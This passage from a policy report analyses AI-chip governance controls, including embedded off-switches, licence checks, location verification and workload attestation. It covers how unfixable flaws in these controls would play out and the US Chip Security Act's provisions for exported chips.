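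In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues described licences that would state a minimum firmware version. A data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, could deliver these licences to data centres that are cut off from outside networks. They left open how a guarantee processor should recover from a faulty update without weakening its security.

### Thousands of off-switches that nobody can change

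*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes a design for circuits that nobody can correct. It uses thousands of security blocks, which is meant to ensure that no single break-in matters. Each block performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, and does so only while it has permission.

The blocks themselves generate the random numbers described earlier, and each block needs a separate licence from the authoriser for its own number. The block verifies the licence with a public key wired into its circuits and adds the granted amount to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's results become useless.

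To unlock this chip, its owner has to get past thousands of separate locks without damaging the logic next to them. The main adversary the paper considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Editing each block's wiring would require thousands of precise cuts per chip, at a scale finer than most circuit-editing equipment can manage. The main design also stores no secret on the chip, so the owner has no key to extract.

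The blocks take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to verify signatures, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. They may still complicate the chip's layout. Each block also adds a 16-byte random number to the data sent to the authoriser. The ten or so kilobytes mentioned earlier would cover roughly a thousand blocks, while 10,000 would need 160 kilobytes.

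Identical copies of a block don't protect against a design error, because if a flaw in the signature check lets one copy accept a false licence, the others will accept it too. The paper therefore recommends putting several different designs on the same chip, with different layouts and different signature algorithms, including some quantum-resistant ones. One variant replaces the random-number generator with a counter made of about 2,000 fuses, enough for daily licences over five years.

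Another variant uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. For each licence, the block selects 50 of the bits at random, and the licence is valid only if it contains their values. After 100 monthly licences, the owner may have seen up to half of the secret bits. The owner would then know, on average, 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the rest, which could take about 2^25, or 34 million, attempts. With a one-second delay after each attempt, the guessing could take about a year.

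If flaws in different block designs are independent, using a variety of designs protects against flaws that accept false licences but increases the risk that one will reject valid licences. The paper warns that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use. The chip needs every block to work, so its owner must defeat all the designs to run it without permission, while a single faulty design can stop it.

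| Designs on the chip | Chance that the owner can bypass all of them | Chance that at least one blocks legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 9.6% |

The real chances would not be independent, because the same engineers might misread the same specification. For the second risk, the paper proposes using the methods chipmakers already apply to other components. Those methods work well before manufacture, but they don't help with a fault that appears after sale. A manufacturer could include a way to switch off a faulty block, but the chip's owner would then try to switch off the other blocks with it.

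The authoriser's key is also permanent. If someone steals it, the chips will accept the thief's licences for as long as they work, and if the authoriser loses it, the chips will stop working permanently. The paper suggests dividing the key among several parties, keeping backups in different places and using a different key for each batch of chips. These precautions limit the damage, but none of them lets the authoriser replace the key in an existing chip.

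Ansari compares this design with the guarantee processor. The blocks provide redundancy but are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single boundary to defend. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but it is a single point of failure.

### Finding flaws before manufacture

Any fixed part is safer if someone finds its mistakes while the manufacturer can still change the design. Formal verification, which proves that a circuit obeys its rules, suits the small parts described here because it is far more realistic for a block of 9,000 logic gates than for a whole accelerator. Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA appears to have formally verified security logic on the small processors inside its GPUs. But a proof assumes that the circuit behaves as designed, and an owner can make it briefly misbehave by disturbing the chip's power supply or shining a laser at it.

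Publishing the design lets outsiders check it for mistakes and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Ansari names the open-source root-of-trust designs OpenTitan and Caliptra as candidates for the guarantee processor. Attackers can study a published design too, a risk some security-chip makers now accept. COSIC (2026), a cryptography group at KU Leuven, reports that one of its researchers and a colleague from the chip company Tropic Square presented tests of the TROPIC01 chip under the title "Open Samples, Open Findings".

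Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, went further with the RP2350, a microcontroller that sells for about a dollar and has secure boot. In August 2024 it offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret stored in the chip's write-once memory. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries, according to its *Security through transparency*, and Hextree, a security firm it had hired, found another weakness. All five attacks required physical access to the chip.

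| Where the weakness was | Remedy for chips already sold | Corrected in the next version? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit that reads the security settings | None | Yes |
| Signature check in the boot ROM | None | Yes |
| Restart function in the boot ROM | Permanently disable a related feature | Yes |
| Boot ROM code that locks the memory | Disable firmware loading over USB | Yes |
| The one-time-writable memory itself | Store secrets in a disguised form | No |

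The fourth remedy shows the difficulty with a small core again, because it also takes away a way to update the chip.

The corrected version, called A4, went on sale in July 2025. The company replaced the boot ROM by changing only some of the wiring layers. It also withdrew its remaining stock of the old version. But Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* reports that the company had by then sold more than half a million of its own boards, not counting the chips in other companies' products. The contest had begun at about the same time as sales, so its findings came too late for many buyers. An AI chip's manufacturer could avoid this by giving researchers samples several months before mass production, though competitive pressure to sell the chip quickly would make the delay expensive.

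Ledger Donjon, a hardware-wallet maker's security team, later extracted the A4's secret as well. Its paper *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack that requires cutting into the chip's package and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. Although the chip can still be broken, the contest's results led the company to remove several weaknesses, including two that had no remedy on existing chips.

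A contest is harder to interpret when nobody wins. Raspberry Pi's second contest, on the encryption that protects the chip's firmware, had no winner after almost six months. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), the company then removed some of the defences and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. The encryption may be strong, but the $20,000 prize may also have been too small to attract well-equipped attackers, since it would pay for less than a tenth of Ledger Donjon's equipment. An owner with thousands of restricted AI chips could gain far more by keeping a flaw secret, so a contest for an AI chip would need a much larger prize to be good evidence of that owner's chances of finding one.

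### Seals and inspections while a flaw remains

Replacing a flawed chip with a corrected one may take years. If exploiting the flaw requires opening the server or attaching equipment, a tamper-evident enclosure can compensate for the flaw in the meantime. Tampering with the enclosure leaves marks that an inspector can find, though the enclosure doesn't stop the owner from getting in.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors routinely examine a random sample of the enclosures around monitoring devices instead of opening every server. If an owner had tampered with 5 per cent of 2,500 servers, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them. If the owner had tampered with only 1 per cent, the chance would be 45 per cent. Sampling therefore works best against large-scale cheating, which matters most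 for a rule on big training runs.

Tamper-evident enclosures are simpler than tamper-responsive ones, which use sensors to detect a break-in and then disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne think seals and cameras of the sort used to monitor nuclear materials would be fairly easy to adapt, although some older seals were not secure. Both kinds of enclosure must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without letting tools in. A larger enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design, but a single breach exposes every chip inside, and technicians must open it whenever a chip fails. With a tamper-responsive enclosure, a false alarm could destroy working chips.

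A seal doesn't help if the owner can exploit the flaw through the chip's normal interface, as Blaze did with Clipper. Inspectors then have to watch what the chips do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime with on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and checks that rerun declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. If these can't provide enough assurance, the operator turns the hardware off and inspectors verify that it stays off. A shutdown works however badly the control has failed, but owners will resist it because, at the earlier figure, 20,000 idle accelerators cost $1.2 million a day.

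Some of these measures could be ready soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could jointly monitor the entrances of data centres within two years, and proposes aiming cameras at the chips to detect whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Inspectors also have to know where the chips are, so they would miss smuggled ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it had identified held only 15 per cent of the total.

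### When a control should be changeable

Whether a control should be changeable depends on whom its designers trust least, and on how likely they are to have made a mistake.

| Threat | Which control copes better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A design mistake that appears after sale | Changeable | The manufacturer can correct it, if the owner installs the fix |
| A rule that no longer fits how developers train models | Changeable | New firmware can carry a new rule |
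| Theft of the key that signs licences | Changeable | An update can replace the matching public key |
| Theft or misuse of the key that signs updates | Fixed | No update can remove the control |
| An owner who refuses updates | Fixed, if the design is sound | The owner has nothing to refuse |
| An owner with laboratory equipment | Fixed and spread across the chip | The owner has to defeat thousands of circuits |

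For the first generation of any chip-level control, mistakes seem a more likely danger than malicious updates. The RP2350's makers designed it to resist attack, but researchers found five weaknesses within months. A new licence check for AI chips would face better-funded opponents, so its makers should expect to correct it. Rival states under a treaty might fear a malicious update more than a mistake, especially if one of them designs most of the chips. They would have a stronger reason to want circuits that cannot be changed, but they would also lose more if a flaw in those circuits stopped legitimate work.

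A chip could combine off-switch blocks with an updatable guarantee processor. The blocks would enforce only the need for a current licence, a simple rule that engineers can test thoroughly and may never need to change. The guarantee processor would measure the chip's work and apply the more complicated rules, and the authoriser would issue licences only to chips whose guarantee processor was up to date. Withholding licences would then work against an owner who refused to correct the processor's firmware, because a flaw in that firmware could not override the off-switch blocks. However, the chip would need both sets of hardware, and a mistake in the blocks would still be permanent.

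## What unfixable flaws mean for location checks, licences and off-switches

Nobody yet sells a chip that combines off-switch blocks with an updatable guarantee processor, so a government that wants chip-level controls in the next few years has to choose something simpler. Location checks, workload attestation, licences and off-switches can all have unfixable flaws, but the consequences differ from one control to another.

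The effect of a flaw depends largely on whether the control fails open, letting everything through, or fails closed, blocking legitimate use. Some controls can fail either way. A licence check, for example, fails open if it accepts a forged licence and fails closed if it rejects a genuine one. The chip's owner will quickly complain about a rejected licence, but may not report an accepted forgery for years.

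### Ping-based location checks

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared ways of locating exported chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET preferred ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a server, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It considered this more robust than inventory software, video inspections or mail-in inspections.

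Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a round trip of 1 millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server, and each further millisecond allows up to 150 kilometres more. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is close, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested network. An owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so relaying the messages through a computer near the server does not help. If a smuggler forwards a message from a server in Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,750 kilometres away, the reply will take at least 25 milliseconds.

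How fast the reply must be depends on the distance to China. The nearest part of China is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so any reply within 12 milliseconds rules China out. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so even a 1-millisecond reply would leave some doubt. Real connections are also slower than the theoretical limit, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200,000 kilometres a second, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delay. A chip that really is in Hanoi could easily fail a test strict enough to exclude China, and inspectors would then have to check it.

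The chip also needs time to sign its reply. Suppose the server assumes that signing takes 5 milliseconds and subtracts this from every measurement. If a chip signs in 1 millisecond, the server subtracts 4 milliseconds too much, and the owner could hide the chip up to 600 kilometres further away than the server calculates.

The operator can correct most such mistakes after the chips have gone abroad. It can move or add servers, lower the time limit or change the allowance for signing. If the code that answers the message is faulty, the manufacturer can issue new firmware, and the operator can reject replies from chips whose attestation reports show the old version.

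A leaked identity key is much harder to deal with, because someone with a copy can answer location checks from the approved address while the chip runs elsewhere. If the leak exposed the secret in the fuses, new firmware does not help, and the manufacturer cannot replace the secret unless the design has spare fuses for a second one. The operator might notice if both the chip and the copy responded, but a smuggler would keep the chip offline. Revoking the key stops the copy from working, but it also harms any honest buyer who now has the chip.

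A smuggler may not need a key, because a location check does not stop a chip from computing. The smuggler can disconnect the chip and keep using it, and the regulator will not know why it has stopped responding. Chips in lawful use also stop responding during repairs, power cuts and moves. If one chip in a thousand is offline for an innocent reason, a fleet of 100,000 will produce 100 false leads at any time. The loss of a shipment of 2,400 chips from one address would stand out, but the loss of 20 chips from several data centres might not.

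CSET expects location checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling harder, but warns that the checks' "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It also wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Workload attestation

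Workload attestation depends on the same kind of key, but its reports cover past work, so some of the damage is permanent even if engineers can fix the flaw. The code that counts a chip's operations would probably be in firmware or a guarantee processor, where the manufacturer could correct it, but the correction would apply only to future work.

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a faulty counter misses a fifth of them. A developer that reported 9 × 10^25 operations would have performed about 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the limit. The regulator could recalculate the old totals if the counter always missed exactly a fifth, but nobody could reconstruct them from the reports if the owner could choose which operations it missed.

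A stolen signing key has a similar effect. The regulator may not know when the theft happened, so it has to doubt every report the chip has signed. It therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the key, such as power and network measurements, or saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors could rerun the training between two of these copies and check whether the result matches the later one.

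Broken attestation does not stop a chip by itself, but it can if the chip's licence depends on the attestation report. In May 2025, a clerical error in Intel's list gave a lower rating to machines whose owners had installed every necessary fix. If a regulator had licensed only machines with the best rating, the error would have shut these machines down.

### Licences, off-switches and a comparison

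Licences and off-switches are designed to stop a chip from running, so a fault in either can disable a chip that should be working. The table compares them with location checks and workload attestation.

| Control | Where its critical code and secrets are | Repairable remotely | Permanent | How it usually fails | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Timing rule on servers; reply code in firmware; identity key derived from fuses | Timing rule, server positions, reply code | Leak of the fused secret; boot ROM flaws | Open: the chip keeps running | Inspections; a register of chips |
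| Workload attestation | Counting code in firmware or a guarantee processor; signing key derived from fuses | Counting code, for future work | Leak of the fused secret; gaps in past records | Open, often unnoticed | Rerunning declared work; power and network measurements |
| Offline licensing | Check and public key in firmware; record of used licences in fuses | Check and public key, if the owner installs the update | Boot ROM flaws; exhausted fuses | Open if it accepts false licences; closed if valid ones fail or stop arriving | Inspections; conditions on further chip sales |
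| Embedded off-switch | Check and public key in circuits | The authoriser's servers only | Any flaw on the chip | Closed, unless the owner defeats every block | Several block designs on each chip; inspections |

Firmware licensing is easier to repair after an accident than after a successful attack. The owner has to install the update, and after an attack the owner may prefer to keep the flaw.

### False lockouts in a large training run

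Even a very reliable licence check can disrupt training on a large cluster, because a synchronised run needs all its chips at once. If 100,000 accelerators train one model for 60 days using the 6.8-day licences from Petrie's example, each chip renews its licence nearly nine times, for a total of about 880,000 renewals.

If a chip wrongly rejects a valid licence, the whole training run stops. Suppose each stop wastes an hour, half of it redoing work lost since the last checkpoint and half replacing the server and restarting. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, that hour costs $250,000 for a run on 100,000 accelerators.

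| Chance that a renewal fails | Expected lockouts in 60 days | Average time between them | Cost of the lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.9 | 68 days | $0.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 6.8 days | $2.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 88 | 16 hours | $22 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 880 | 1.6 hours | $220 million |

The whole run costs $360 million. An error rate of one in a million would be hard to notice among ordinary hardware faults. At one in a thousand, the cluster would spend well over half its time recovering, even though that rate might seem excellent for a single chip.

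A better design could prevent most of these stops. In Petrie's minimal version, the chip looks for its next licence only when the meter reaches zero, so a rejection halts it immediately. If the chip checked the next licence a day early and rejected it, the operator could request another while the chip was still working. The operator could also renew all the licences together, just after saving a checkpoint. Even with a failure rate of one in a thousand, the run would then stop about nine times instead of 880, though the operator would have to replace around 100 chips each time.

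Each part of an embedded off-switch needs to be much more reliable. With 10,000 blocks on a chip, the cluster would have a billion blocks, and every one would have to accept its licence. To keep a whole chip's failure rate down to one in a million, each block could wrongly reject only about one licence in 10 billion.

These figures apply to failures that happen independently. A mistake in shared firmware or at the licensing server could stop all 100,000 chips on the same day, which would cost the operator $6 million for each day the cluster was idle. A few unused licences would help an operator through a server failure, but a dishonest operator could use them to postpone a security fix.

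### A lockout that blocks its own repair

The worst reliability fault would make a chip reject every valid licence and also prevent it from accepting an update. This could happen if the main firmware handled both jobs and halted at the licence check before reaching the update code. Even if the manufacturer had a fix within days and every owner wanted it, the chips could not install it.

A mistake with rollback protection could do the same. If an update meant to raise the minimum firmware version to 8 raises it to 80 instead, the chip will reject every existing release. The manufacturer can recover the chip by signing a corrected version numbered 80, provided the update code works. If the mistake blows every fuse in the counter, there may be no higher number left for the next security fix.

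Technicians might be able to rewrite the firmware memory by hand. At eight accelerators per server, the 100,000 accelerators would fill 12,500 servers. At 20 minutes per server, a team of ten would need about ten weeks. Even if each server returned to service as soon as it was ready, the idle time would cost roughly $220 million. If the fault were in circuits, boot ROM or fuses, the operator would have to replace the chips, which would cost $3 billion at an illustrative $30,000 each. The manufacturer might first need a respin, because every chip of that model would have the same fault.

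If the chips could still accept firmware, the manufacturer would also be under pressure to get them working quickly by signing a version without the licence check. But the signature would stay valid, as it did on NVIDIA's unrestricted RTX 3060 driver, and anyone who kept a copy of the firmware could use it to avoid licences later. An emergency release would be safer if it worked only on named chips and allowed only a limited amount of computing.

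A recovery program like the one described earlier would let a locked chip install a correction if the program ran before the licence check. It would add code to an early and sensitive part of the start-up process, but that seems worth accepting in order to be able to reverse a mistaken lockout. NVIDIA's objection to kill switches is strongest against designs that lack such a way to recover.

### The Chip Security Act

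US lawmakers have mostly avoided these lockout problems by focusing on finding smuggled chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also ordered a study of workload verification and of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have included an off-switch. By July, a House draft had added on-site audits and company certifications as examples of acceptable mechanisms.

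The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. Rehman explains that the Commerce Department would choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, and that a single type would be enough.

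Huizenga offered a later version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists the options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination
- periodic attestations by a US company, or by another organisation that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
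- ping-based location verification, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Under the second option, the US company would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. These attestations are statements by a company, so they do not depend on a key in the chip.

The options give the department a fallback if one mechanism fails. But Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the word "periodic" does not require audits to be unannounced. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or at very short notice.

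Both 2026 versions allow a year for the first mechanisms, twice as long as the original bill did. The department must assess within two years of enactment whether the mechanisms need improvement, and then has up to two more years to require any improvements. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, exporters may not need the first mechanisms until December 2027 or improved ones until December 2030. Rehman considers this far too slow. These are deadlines, so the department could move faster.

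The bill deals only indirectly with flaws found later. Under the March version, the department must require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination. The June version lets the department choose whether to require one. Both allow a "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism before the report is due. These provisions suit a disconnected chip or a faulty server. They do not require a manufacturer to correct a flaw that affects every chip of a model, or an owner to install the correction, and they include no procedure for flaws that nobody can repair.

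The later assessments come closer to addressing unfixable flaws. In the June version, the department must repeat its assessment every year for three years after the first. In these repeat assessments, it must consider how easily owners could tamper with the mechanisms, whether the mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities, and how much it would cost to defeat them "at-scale". That cost corresponds to *F* + *cN* for a large number of chips, so the department could use it to distinguish a flaw that needs laboratory work on each chip from a class-wide one.

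However, any improved mechanism would apply only when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so an owner who keeps a flawed chip in the same data centre would not have to add it. The bill still lets the department verify the ownership and location of exported chips in any manner it considers appropriate. If a location check failed, the department could send inspectors, if the host country let them in.

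The June version also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a limit on where the chip will work) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group that supports the bill, had described similar protection for chips' functionality in March. The June wording does not clearly forbid such measures, but it makes them less likely. A flawed mechanism under the Act would therefore usually fail open, meaning that the chip would keep working while the regulator was unsure where it was.

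The Act covers data-centre AI chips abroad but not central processing units (CPUs). The TEE.fail attack defeated NVIDIA's attestation by forging the report from the host computer's CPU. A location check that relied on the host would therefore depend on a part that the Act does not cover.

### The Act's place in the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers can use it to pass measures that might fail on their own. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures in the act, and that China denounced the restrictions. It was uncertain whether the measures would be included. The year before, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI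 Act.

Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, released the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version includes all three measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act restricts chip-making equipment. Support grew after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China.

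The South Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that the US defence authorisation bill would require exported data-centre AI chips to have security mechanisms for detecting diversion. On 9 December the bill still needed approval from the House and Senate and the president's signature. The House could vote that week, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the bill within days. Negotiators may have changed some of the deadlines and definitions since June.

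### Arguments over the Act

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review in a November interview, summarised by Newsroom America, that the company's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account.

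Nvidia's own products support Foster on the basic question. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the company announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips, and that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) reports that Nvidia made the tool compulsory for overseas neoclouds less than a year later, and at the same time created the post of compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board.

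Location reporting is therefore feasible for at least the 100,000 GPUs that the tool covers. But it remains untested against a determined smuggler, because a cloud company that wants to keep buying chips has little reason to deceive Nvidia. CSET thinks regulators should at first let companies use whichever method they prefer, so that the industry can test several before the government decides whether to require one. It expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial".

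Critics also worry about how these controls would affect honest owners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip and doubts that location verification would work reliably at scale. It says Clipper's flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", which is misleading because the flaw kept investigators out rather than letting strangers in.

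The concern about new vulnerabilities does not depend on Clipper. A chip that answers location messages needs code to receive data from a network, and the EDK II flaw was a mistake in that kind of code. An intruder who exploited a similar mistake might get into the firmware of a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong. Engineers can make the reply code small and keep it separate from the rest of the firmware, and the manufacturer can correct it later. The June version also does not direct the department to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

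Supporters answer the feasibility objection by arguing that a software update is enough. The June version is consistent with this, since it does not direct the department to require new hardware and its ping-based option relies on software or firmware. An update could reach existing chips without adding new flaws to their circuits, but it would still depend on each chip's boot ROM and identity key, including any flaws they already have.

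Supporters also argue that an imperfect check would still make smuggling riskier, and CSET's analysis supports this. If a check exposed only one illegal shipment in five, a smuggler would have an 11 per cent chance of completing ten shipments undetected (0.8^10). But this calculation assumes that the risk to each shipment is independent. If the smuggler had a cheap way to copy the identity key from any chip of that model, a method that worked on the first shipment would probably work on the other nine.
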